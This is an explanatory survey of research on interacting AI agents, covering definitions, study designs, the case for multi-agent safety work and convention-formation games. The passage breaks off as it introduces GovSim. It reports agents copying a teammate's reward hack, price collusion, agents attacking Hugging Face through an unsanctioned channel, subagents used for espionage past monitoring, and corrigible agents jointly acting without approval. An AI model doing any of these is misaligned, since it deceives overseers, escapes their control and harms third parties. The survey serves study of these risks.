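# Experiments on how AI agents interact: methods, findings and who does the research

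## What it means to study interaction between AI agents

In experiments on interaction between AI agents, researchers put two or more AI systems in contact and record what happens. The systems may play a game for points, set prices in a small market, write a program together or read each other's messages on a live server. Most tests of AI grade a single model's answer to a task, whereas interaction experiments examine what a group does and how each member's behaviour changes when the others are present. The subjects today are mostly language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Universities, AI companies and nonprofit organisations run these studies.

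### Agents, principals and systems

An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, using tools, memory or messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary program code that builds the model's prompts, carries out its tool calls and feeds back the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same arrangement as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. By the report's definition, a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent because it has no such loop.

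Many agents can run on the same model at once. Reid and colleagues count each running copy as a separate agent because each has its own context (roughly, the text it has read and written so far). A study with 256 agents may therefore use only one model, and if many of those agents do the same thing, the shared model may be the reason.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, such as the traveller who wants a flight booked or the airline whose agent answers the traveller. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and directs for part of a task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, which hands pieces of a job to subagents. The subagents serve the same principal as the agent that directs them. A swarm is a large group of agents working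 at the same time, without a fixed chain of command.

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the actions of one can affect another. The effect can pass through any channel, and Reid and colleagues list structured calls between programs, messages in plain language, and files that several agents read and write. Agents that never communicate, and have no sign that others exist, still form a system if one can delete a file that another needs. Agents running on machines isolated from each other do not, however many there are.

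Much then depends on how many principals the agents act for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the nonprofit Cooperative AI Foundation, separates single-principal from multi-principal systems. A company that sets ten coding agents to work on one product is a single principal. It can read every log, rewrite every instruction and stop every agent. When a shopper's agent haggles with a shop's agent on a marketplace, the two agents legitimately have different goals, and neither principal can inspect or switch off the other's agent. Reid and colleagues further divide multi-principal systems by whether somebody, such as the marketplace's operator, sets common rules for everyone present or nobody does, as on much of the open internet.

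Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other practitioners in mid-2026 and found that organisations seldom connected agents to one another on purpose. Coding was the main exception. Some of the experiments therefore involve arrangements that are not yet common in business.

Researchers who write that agents "cooperate", "cheat" or "believe" mostly mean it as shorthand. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses such terms strictly for observable behaviour and for what agents report about themselves, with no claim about an inner life. The same reading applies throughout this subject.

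### What a test of one agent cannot show

Suppose two coding agents have to edit the same settings file. Agent A is adding a new feature, and its instructions are to lock the file before editing and release the lock only when the program passes its tests. Agent B has to add the address of a database, and its instructions are never to write to a file that somebody else has locked. Both sets of instructions are sensible. But if A's tests cannot pass until the database address is in the file, A keeps the lock while it waits for the tests to pass, B waits for the lock, and neither ever finishes.

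Both agents pass when tested alone. A gets a file that already contains the address, B gets a file without a lock, and each completes its job without breaking a rule. The fault lies in the combination of two instructions, which does not appear in the log of either solo run.

Something similar happened at Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes giving many agents equal status and letting them claim tasks through a shared file with a lock. Agents held the lock too long or never released it. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This ended the waiting, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes.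 Cursor got better results by having planner agents create tasks and worker agents complete them.

Besides hindering an agent, a group can change what it does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by a trick their instructions forbade. Earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading is called reward hacking. With the same model in both cases, 4% of agents cheated when the shared record of teammates' work held only honest attempts, and 94% cheated when it held a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

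Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an experimenter can run this kind of test on a single model by writing the teammate's contribution by hand. Such a test measures how one agent reacts to a teammate. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson accepts that single-agent tests might in theory bring out the same worrying behaviour, but points out that they cannot show how a whole swarm would develop. In a live group, each agent's reaction becomes part of what the next agent reads, so after a few rounds the group may reach a situation that no experimenter thought to script.

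### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the ways a group can fail by whether the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same outcome. Drivers, for example, are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but not if they mix the two. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

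Conflict arises when agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. This definition covers price wars and overfished lakes as well as actual fighting. Much of this conflict comes from social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. The report's example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the others. This is convenient for one user, but if every diner has such an assistant, restaurants appear full while their tables stand empty.

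Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted. For example, from 2017 many German filling stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically, using data such as past prices and the weather. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. They take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude. The owners did not need to agree on anything for this to happen. Collusion also includes agents working together towards a shared goal when their principals meant them to work separately.

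Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents become better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they come from the agents' interests, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

The scheme does not catch everything. An agent that copies a teammate's cheat has no quarrel with the teammate and has made no pact with it either. For cases like that the more useful part of the report is its list of seven risk factors, conditions that make a failure more likely whatever the agents' goals:

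- information asymmetries, where one agent has information that another lacks;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours bad habits;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to one another in a feedback loop;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises (or can make believable threats);
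- emergent agency, where a collection of harmless parts acquires goals or abilities that none of them has;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks that only become possible with several agents.

The foundation announced the taxonomy in *New Report* (2025), where its staff wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. By August 2026, Anderson, who works at the foundation, could cite three serious incidents from the previous year that involved groups of agents.

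### How researchers study interaction

The methods are older than language models. Since at least the 1970s, social scientists have built agent-based models, which simulate many simple agents following fixed rules. In one such model, agents move house when too few neighbours resemble them, and the whole town develops a pattern that none of the rules specify. In computer science, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates multi-agent research to the 1980s, when engineers wrote agents by hand and devised protocols for dividing work among them. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn alongside each other by trial and error for a numerical reward, became prominent next. By 2017 researchers were using it to study social dilemmas that unfold over many moves. Experiments with populations of language models date from 2023, when a group at Stanford and Google put 25 of them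 into a simulated town as characters with jobs and memories. These agents differed from earlier ones because they brought habits from human text, and nobody had written rules for them or trained them for the simulation.

Current studies use six main designs, which differ in how much the researcher controls and how closely the setting resembles real use. Each has weaknesses that matter when comparing results.

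In a game with fixed payoffs, the researcher decides in advance what each player earns for every combination of choices. One pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had between three and eight sellers with identical costs. The researchers varied whether the sellers had a private channel, and looked at the prices the sellers set and any agreements they reached.

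In a simulated population, agents interact over many rounds in a small artificial world, often with a resource to share. GovSim, a 2024 test described by Hammond and colleagues, gives agents a lake to fish, a pasture to graze or an industry that pollutes. Its makers varied the scenario, tested fifteen models and measured whether the resource survived. With the best model, it survived in 54% of cases. In some simulated populations, the agents stand in for people, and researchers hope to learn about human society. Applying those results to people requires further evidence that the agents behave as people do.

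Other researchers give agents a job to do and a workspace with real tools: computers, code and a place to post messages. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. It varied the model, the number of agents and the instructions about roles. It measured what share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the common code, and how much other agents had written in each agent's files. In a second workspace, three copies of a model were each told to translate the same program into a different programming language. The researchers recorded whether the conflict ended by force, by truce or because all but one agent gave up, or did not end.

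A randomised experiment assigns agents by chance to conditions that differ in one respect, so any difference in behaviour must come from that respect or from luck. This design suits AI agents well because a researcher can start thousands of copies from the same point. Vaid ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered them all, making the hypotheses and planned analysis public before the data came in. Some changed only the label on a cheat in the shared record, from "accepted" to "rejected". Others varied the network that connected the agents, or the warnings that honest agents posted. The main measure in every experiment was the share of agents that cheated.

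Studies that observe live agents give up that control. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with email accounts, a chat server and command of their own machines, and let twenty AI researchers talk to them, help them and try to trick them for two weeks. The researchers tried whatever occurred to them instead of following assigned conditions, and the result was eleven case studies, plus some failed attacks. One clear case is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but not to estimate how often it would show up.

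Investigators of an incident start work after it has happened and do not vary any conditions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises working out what had happened. They drew on more than a thousand transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, and they sorted the messages by purpose, counted the agents that joined in and reconstructed the order of events. OpenAI supplied the records and had the right to remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators state that, except where noted,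 it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

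## The argument for making these experiments a priority

AI safety researchers have mostly worked on making individual agents safer, and studying groups of agents takes time away from that work. In August 2024, Soto, a graduate student in mathematical logic who works on AI safety, argued for shifting some of that effort to groups. Soto's post, *The need for multi-agent experiments*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish and debate their work. It predates most of the language-model experiments that people now cite, so it shows what one early advocate hoped such experiments would achieve.

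### The 2024 proposal

Soto worries that AI agents could reduce people's control over where society goes, and describes two steps by which it might happen. First, people put agents with certain properties into certain positions. Then the agents interact with one another and with everything else, and large changes may follow. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has traditionally dealt with the first step. Soto thinks anyone who considers the second step unimportant now has to explain why.

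The post names three conditions that must hold for the work to matter:

- no single AI gets so far ahead that it alone decides the future;
- researchers can align single agents well enough, since many remedies for groups depend on that;
- capable AI does not solve coordination problems by itself.

On the third condition, Soto put the chance at 65% that sufficiently intelligent AIs, each aligned with its own principal, would not automatically solve catastrophic conflict. This is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and the other two conditions get no number at all. Since all three have to hold together, the overall chance is probably well below 65%. (If each had a 65% chance and they were independent, it would be about 27%.)

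The proposed experiments would put populations of language-model agents into open-ended simulated environments, change one detail at a time and measure how well the whole population does. They could test whether it helps if agents can make believable commitments or see into each other's workings, when they also make mistakes. They could also test how readily a model should refuse requests, given the number and skill of bad actors. Other experiments could find which small change to an agent does the most good if every agent gets it, and which does the most if only a minority does. Larger experiments could compare systems of government, audits or negotiation procedures by how well they prevent a few agents from gathering all the power.

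Soto argues that mathematics cannot replace these experiments, because some dynamics appear only at a scale and level of detail that theoretical models leave out. Armies run wargames for the same reason. Experiments on AI also have an advantage over most simulations, because researchers can test the very agents they are worried about.

The post describes four obstacles. Computing power is limited, so researchers can try only a few of the possible starting situations and must extrapolate to the rest. AI companies that don't share their methods for running models cheaply may be the only ones able to do the largest experiments. Realism can conflict with safety, because agents with internet access behave more as they would outside an experiment but can also do real damage. Researchers also have to interpret what the agents did, and in large experiments they need AI to do part of the evaluation.

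Soto's biggest worry is that results from short, simple laboratory runs may not generalise to longer, more complicated interactions in the real world. Some of the assumptions needed to generalise may never be testable. Soto hopes that experiments will, for a while, grow faster than the society they imitate. In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* still described the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the bottleneck for research on agents with different principals.

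### Why safe members can make an unsafe group

The two-step argument establishes that interaction could matter, but it leaves open whether a group of safe agents could be unsafe. Anderson argues that it could, because many important safety properties are not compositional, meaning that a group can lack them even when every member has them. A group can also have a dangerous ability that no member has. Anderson's claim does not imply that groups are usually worse than their members.

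For example, Anderson recounts an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Anthropic's model Claude break the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then had Claude subagents carry them out. The harm came from combining the subtasks, and neither the subagents' refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring caught it in time.

There is a proof for one property, corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people oversee it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) showed that agents that are corrigible individually can be incorrigible together. The paper starts from a 2017 model of a single agent with three options: act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0, and acting is worth an amount that the human knows but the agent can only estimate. In this model,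 the agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as either alternative.

Waiting can help because the human will probably block a harmful action, but it can also hurt because the human sometimes errs. Suppose the agent's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratic the human is. Then the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, meaning that it defers as long as it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the human's judgement enough.

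Now suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign, under a marketing manager with a kill switch. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, and the joint value is 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign, run alone, to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. When σ and β are both 1, the limit for deferring is 0.5, so each agent is corrigible on its own. The table shows the value each agent expects from every combination of choices, with agent 1's value first.

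| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48). But if both are waiting, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching its campaign without asking (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Once both have launched, neither gains by changing its choice alone, which makes this cell the table's only Nash equilibrium. Both agents expect less from it than if both had waited. They end up there because an agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

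In general, whether an agent stays corrigible depends on how much its action adds once the other agent has acted. If the values of the two actions simply add up, the other agent's part cancels out of the comparison, and corrigible agents stay corrigible however many there are. It does not cancel when the agents share a budget. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1 expects its own launch to add 0.384. This is above the limit for deferring, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.16 because agent 1 is less uncertain about the effect of changing the mix than about the effect of a whole campaign.

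Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining the values. Their model covers only two agents with fixed beliefs, which choose at the same moment, without exchanging messages, under a single overseer. Communication might let the agents agree to wait, or let one mislead the other. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had earlier found particular cases where designers can make agents corrigible in a multi-agent game by choosing the agents' beliefs about which game they are in and how rational the human is. The two results are compatible, since corrigible groups are possible even though testing each member separately does not guarantee that the group will be corrigible.

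### General intelligence spread across many agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a different reason to study groups. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that are each less than general but have complementary skills.

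The researchers give the example of a financial report that no single agent could have written alone. One agent gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and a coordinator assembles the result. The researchers expect such networks to grow because the most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper, specialised agents. Shared communication standards let those agents find one another and pass work along. General ability could then emerge without anyone setting out to build it, and people might not recognise it straight away.

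More capable models have weakened part of this case, though not the argument from cost. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues could point out that most models failed at software tasks longer than about three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the more one agent can do alone, the less need there is for a patchwork of agents.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with each other in designed markets with four layers of defence: the market's rules, minimum safety standards for every agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The rules would tie each agent to a legal owner, require a deposit that is lost if the agent causes harm, and slow or pause activity when a measure such as the rate of transactions jumps. Overseers would also watch for tasks that the network can routinely solve but no single agent can.

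They acknowledge that such a market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and that every channel through which it does so can also let harm spread beyond the market. Human checkers may not keep up with the volume either. They therefore want people to build and evaluate prototype markets, starting with narrow uses, which is close to what Soto proposes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) had already described one suitable setting, an agent economy sealed off from the human one and created for safe experimentation.

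### The case for other priorities

Some researchers expect that the first AI to pass a certain threshold will improve itself too quickly for any rival to keep up. In that case, only that system's own properties would matter much, not how it interacts with others. Soto answers that nobody should be nearly certain of this, and that interactions before such a takeover could shape the system that wins. An older post by Akbir, *Why multi-agent safety is important*, gives a reason to expect several contenders: companies improve their systems by deploying them and collecting data, which takes months or years, so competitors have time to keep up.

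One can now reply more simply that a single dominant system may itself consist of many agents. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's multi-agent team was involved in the company's 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents in parallel on one task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from one company. If one developer did come to dominate, research on how copies of a model influence each other would still be useful, though research on bargaining between rival principals would lose much of its point.

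A second objection is that, although there will be many agents, the best way to improve their interactions is to improve the agents themselves. An honest agent that keeps its promises will avoid a lot of trouble whichever agents it deals with. The post *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* treats the subject as worth investigating but finds little compelling explanation of why interactions between many aligned AIs might be catastrophic. *AGIs as collectives* goes further and leaves open whether a collective would be more dangerous than a single AGI. Tomašev and colleagues lend some support to this doubt, since they think a system of visible transactions may be easier to govern than the inside of one mind.

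Soto agrees that individual agents are the natural place to start and ranks interactions a strong second. The off-switch proof answers part of the objection, because it describes a failure that no test of either agent alone would reveal. But the firm in that case loses an advertising budget, and the objection was about catastrophe. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that individually aligned agents can still use shared finite resources in ways that are collectively unsafe.

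Akbir suggests that good agents might also go bad together by copying each other. A nearly aligned agent sees another get better results by cutting a corner and copies it. The other agent then copies the first, and both drift without any further training. Vaid's cheating experiments fit at least the first step of this pattern. Nobody has yet shown that such drift leads to disaster, so the sceptics still have a point about scale.

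The third objection comes from inside the field and concerns the experiments themselves. Tilli, who works on research and grants at the Cooperative AI Foundation, set it out in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* and then in *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR conference. Suppose language models cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the classic two-player social dilemma. Tilli gives four reasons why this says little about advanced agents in the real world:

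- The game is too simple, and in a more complex one it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Models respond strongly to how the researcher words the game, and they have probably met the famous games in their training data.
- Current models do not pursue goals very consistently, so they may cooperate because they are poor strategists, which gives false reassurance.
- Models may notice that they are in a test and behave differently.

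Tilli would rather study the properties that affect how cooperative an agent is, such as whether it keeps commitments even when that leaves it worse off, predicts what others will do, or takes satisfaction in others' losses. Some researchers would measure how strongly an agent has each property, while others would study how that property changes what happens when agents interact. If both efforts succeed, developers would know which properties to train for and regulators would know which to check.

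Tilli and Soto disagree less than they appear to. Finding out how a property of an agent changes interactions requires experiments on interactions, and Soto's question about which small change to an agent does the most good is an example. Tilli also accepts simulations as a way to check whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted. Tilli objects to using a toy game as a safety test, which Soto, whose own biggest worry was generalisation, never proposed. The objection counts against many published studies of games. It is weaker against experiments that use real tools and long tasks, although a model may recognise those as tests too.

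### What is still neglected

In a 2024 post, Soto called experiments of this kind the most valuable additional work Soto knew of, partly because so few people were doing it. Soto described the neglect as "kind of crazy" and judged existing agents and set-ups not yet good enough to give the needed signal. Both statements need qualifying in 2026. Besides Vaid's experiments, Anthropic has put 45 agents on a shared forum to look for software vulnerabilities, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* offers funding for research on agent populations. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* refers to a growing body of such research. Soto had predicted that the subject would become less neglected if the argument was right.

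Researchers have studied some risks much more than others, though. *Survey of multi-agent LLM evaluations* found 32 papers, of which 26 measured miscoordination and only 5 measured collusion. It found no multi-agent tests for most of the dangers that safety researchers commonly discuss. Companies also do little testing of their own. In August 2026 Anderson looked at system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and found only some basic tests of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5 and one simulated business competition, Vending Bench Arena. Another study of whether agents can coordinate therefore adds less than it would have in 2024, but the argument from neglect still applies to collusion and to testing groups of agents before a model's release.

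## Simple games played by populations of agents

Tilli's complaint about toy games applies most directly to experiments in which a language model repeatedly picks an option from a short list, and does nothing else, while a program keeps score. Researchers keep running them because they are cheap enough to run with hundreds of agents, and because a group's result can be traced back to single choices, which is much harder with a large group of agents that writes software. Most of this work uses either social dilemmas or coordination games. In a coordination game, agents gain by making the same choice, whatever it is.

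### The naming game

The naming game models how a group can come to share a word without anybody deciding on it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all using the same language model, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each names one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt includes its last five games, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a population, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but no reason to care whether the whole group agrees.

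The groups still reached agreement. Matches were rare at first because agents kept meeting partners who had settled on other letters, but then one letter became more common and soon every agent used it. This happened within 15 population rounds for three of the four models, and more slowly for Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose among all 26 letters.

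Some letters won more often than others, even though all were worth the same. One reason is that single agents prefer certain letters. When Llama 3 agents can choose from the whole alphabet, they mostly begin with A, and the group ends on A. But a group can also favour a letter when single agents don't. When the only choices were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance, yet all 40 groups of these agents ended on M.

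The first few games show where this preference comes from. Suppose agent 1 plays agent 2 and agent 3 plays agent 4. Agents 1 and 3 open with Q and their partners with M, so all four lose 50 points. After a match, Llama 3.1 nearly always repeats its letter, and after a failure it nearly always switches to the letter its partner played. So in its second game agent 1 plays M with probability 0.951, while agent 4 plays Q with probability 0.995. If these two meet, they will very probably fail to match again. Averaged over the four possible outcomes of the first game, the probability of M in the second is 0.487, still too close to a half to count as a preference.

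Agent 1 now remembers playing Q against M and then M against Q, while agent 4 remembers playing M against Q and then Q against M. If the model treated the letters alike, swapping them in the history would swap them in the response. Agent 1 picks M with probability 0.549, so agent 4 would pick Q with probability 0.549. Instead, agent 4 picks M with probability 0.848. When two agents with these histories meet in their third game, they match on M about 47% of the time and on Q about 7%. Over the eight most likely histories, the probability of M averages 0.563, which is a small edge, but each match on M gives two more agents a reason to pick it again.

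The single agent thus already had the preference, in how it responds to certain histories, but a test with an empty memory could not reveal it. These responses are still not quite enough to predict the winner, because some histories occur more often than others. For Llama 3.1, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a forecast from the second game that weighted every history equally would predict Q.

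Chat training does not seem to be the cause. The researchers repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without chat training, using two random strings that the model chose about equally often at first. By the second game, it preferred one of them, choosing it with an average probability of 0.63.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group has agreed on a letter, it normally keeps it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups do this by starting them in full agreement on Q or M and adding committed agents, which always play the other letter. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that made the rest switch. The table gives the results. The "favoured" letter is the one that the model's groups usually reach by themselves.

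| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn the favoured letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. In laboratory experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%. The figure varies between models, and for a given model it can depend heavily on which convention the group holds. Somebody who wanted to steer such a group would need few committed agents to push it towards what the model already favours. But the agents had no reason to defend either letter, so the percentages don't show how many committed agents it would take to change a convention that matters to the group.

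### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing their training data, which includes a great deal of social science and possibly papers on the naming game. They gave the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would end up on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation trims an agent's list of words to the last one that matched, which makes repetition trivial.

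In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that the trimming rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that the puzzle is how pairs that have settled on different words come to share one. When they asked each model whether it was facing one opponent or a population, every model answered that it was facing one opponent. An agent that followed the models' advice and stuck with its first successful letter would make it harder for the group to agree. An agent replaying a known route to consensus also would not abandon that consensus for a committed minority.

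The reply is strongest on the bias and the minorities, since nothing in the literature on coordination games would lead a model to prefer M to Q. The critics have a better case on agreement itself. A randomly mixing group will reach agreement if its members repeat their choice after a match and copy their partner's after a failure, and a model could have learned both habits from its training text. This is a serious problem for researchers who want to learn about people, but it matters less to those who want to know what deployed agents will do, because those agents will have learned from much the same text. Barrie and Törnberg themselves point out that prior learning can affect people too, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

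### What changes with the size of the group

The same research group then varied the number of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every history, then used an ordinary program to draw moves from these probabilities. This shortcut gave results close to those of direct runs with the models and made it practical to simulate populations of up to a million agents.

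Interaction could strengthen the agents' initial preferences, reverse them, or create a preference where single agents were neutral. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of a hundred and practically all groups of a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues call the gap between individual and group choices "collective misalignment", by which they don't mean a departure from human values.

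Another experiment about group size also appeared in *Science Advances*, and *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported on it in August 2026. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), had already described the experiment. The agents have no memory and earn no points. Half the group starts with one meaningless letter and half with another. A program then picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of every other agent's current letter and asks which letter it wants to support.

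For nearly all the models, one formula describes the answers. Let m be the share of the group that supports the first letter minus the share that supports the second, so that m is 0 in an evenly split group and 1 in a unanimous one. The probability that an agent picks the first letter is then

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 joins the majority 60% of the time, which merely reproduces the split, while an agent with β = 3 joins it 77% of the time, so the majority grows. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

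Full agreement requires a stronger majority force, β, than a growing majority does, because someone in a large group is likely to stray. When a group is nearly unanimous, each agent picks the minority letter with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, fewer than one strays per round on average if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the list of other agents gets longer, so groups above a certain size almost never agree fully. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is above 1,000, the largest group they tested.

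More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups, and the researchers compare the maximum group sizes with the one or two hundred relationships a person is thought to be able to maintain. Öz advises caution about this comparison, since people hold groups together through language, relationships and institutions, while these agents only read a list of letters. The evidence for the largest groups is also thin, because the time GPT-4 Turbo needed to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

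Population size seems to have opposite effects in the two lines of work. In the naming game, the outcome becomes more certain as groups grow, whereas in De Marzo's experiment larger groups stop agreeing. Flint and colleagues attribute this to what the agents can see. A naming-game agent knows only its last five partners, so its task gets no harder as the population grows, whereas reading a list of 1,000 choices is a different task from reading a list of 50. A designer who wants to encourage or prevent agreement therefore has to consider what each agent sees as well as how many agents there are.

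When agents choose between opinions instead of meaningless letters, they have their own preferences, which can conflict with the majority's. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a term for this preference to the formula. In one test, groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to gender self-identification, but when 90% of agents started on biological sex classification, virtually every group stayed there. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups ended up choosing renewable energy whatever the starting split.

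The researchers also added stubborn agents and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved the 50 ordinary ones to the other opinion, and they kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change. De Marzo and colleagues write of "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but 35 is not a small number relative to 50. "Misaligned" here means that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start, which need not be harmful on a contested political question. Still, the experiment shows how a group of agents without any memory can preserve the effect of an attack, because each agent reads the others' current opinions and follows them.

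### Sharing a resource

In these coordination games, no agent gains by choosing differently from the rest. GovSim, the test with a shared lake, pasture or polluting industry, is a social dilemma. Piatti and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse*. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes groups of five agents, each running its own copy of the same model. Each month every agent decides how much to take. An agent that takes more does better that month, but what is left then has to sustain the group.

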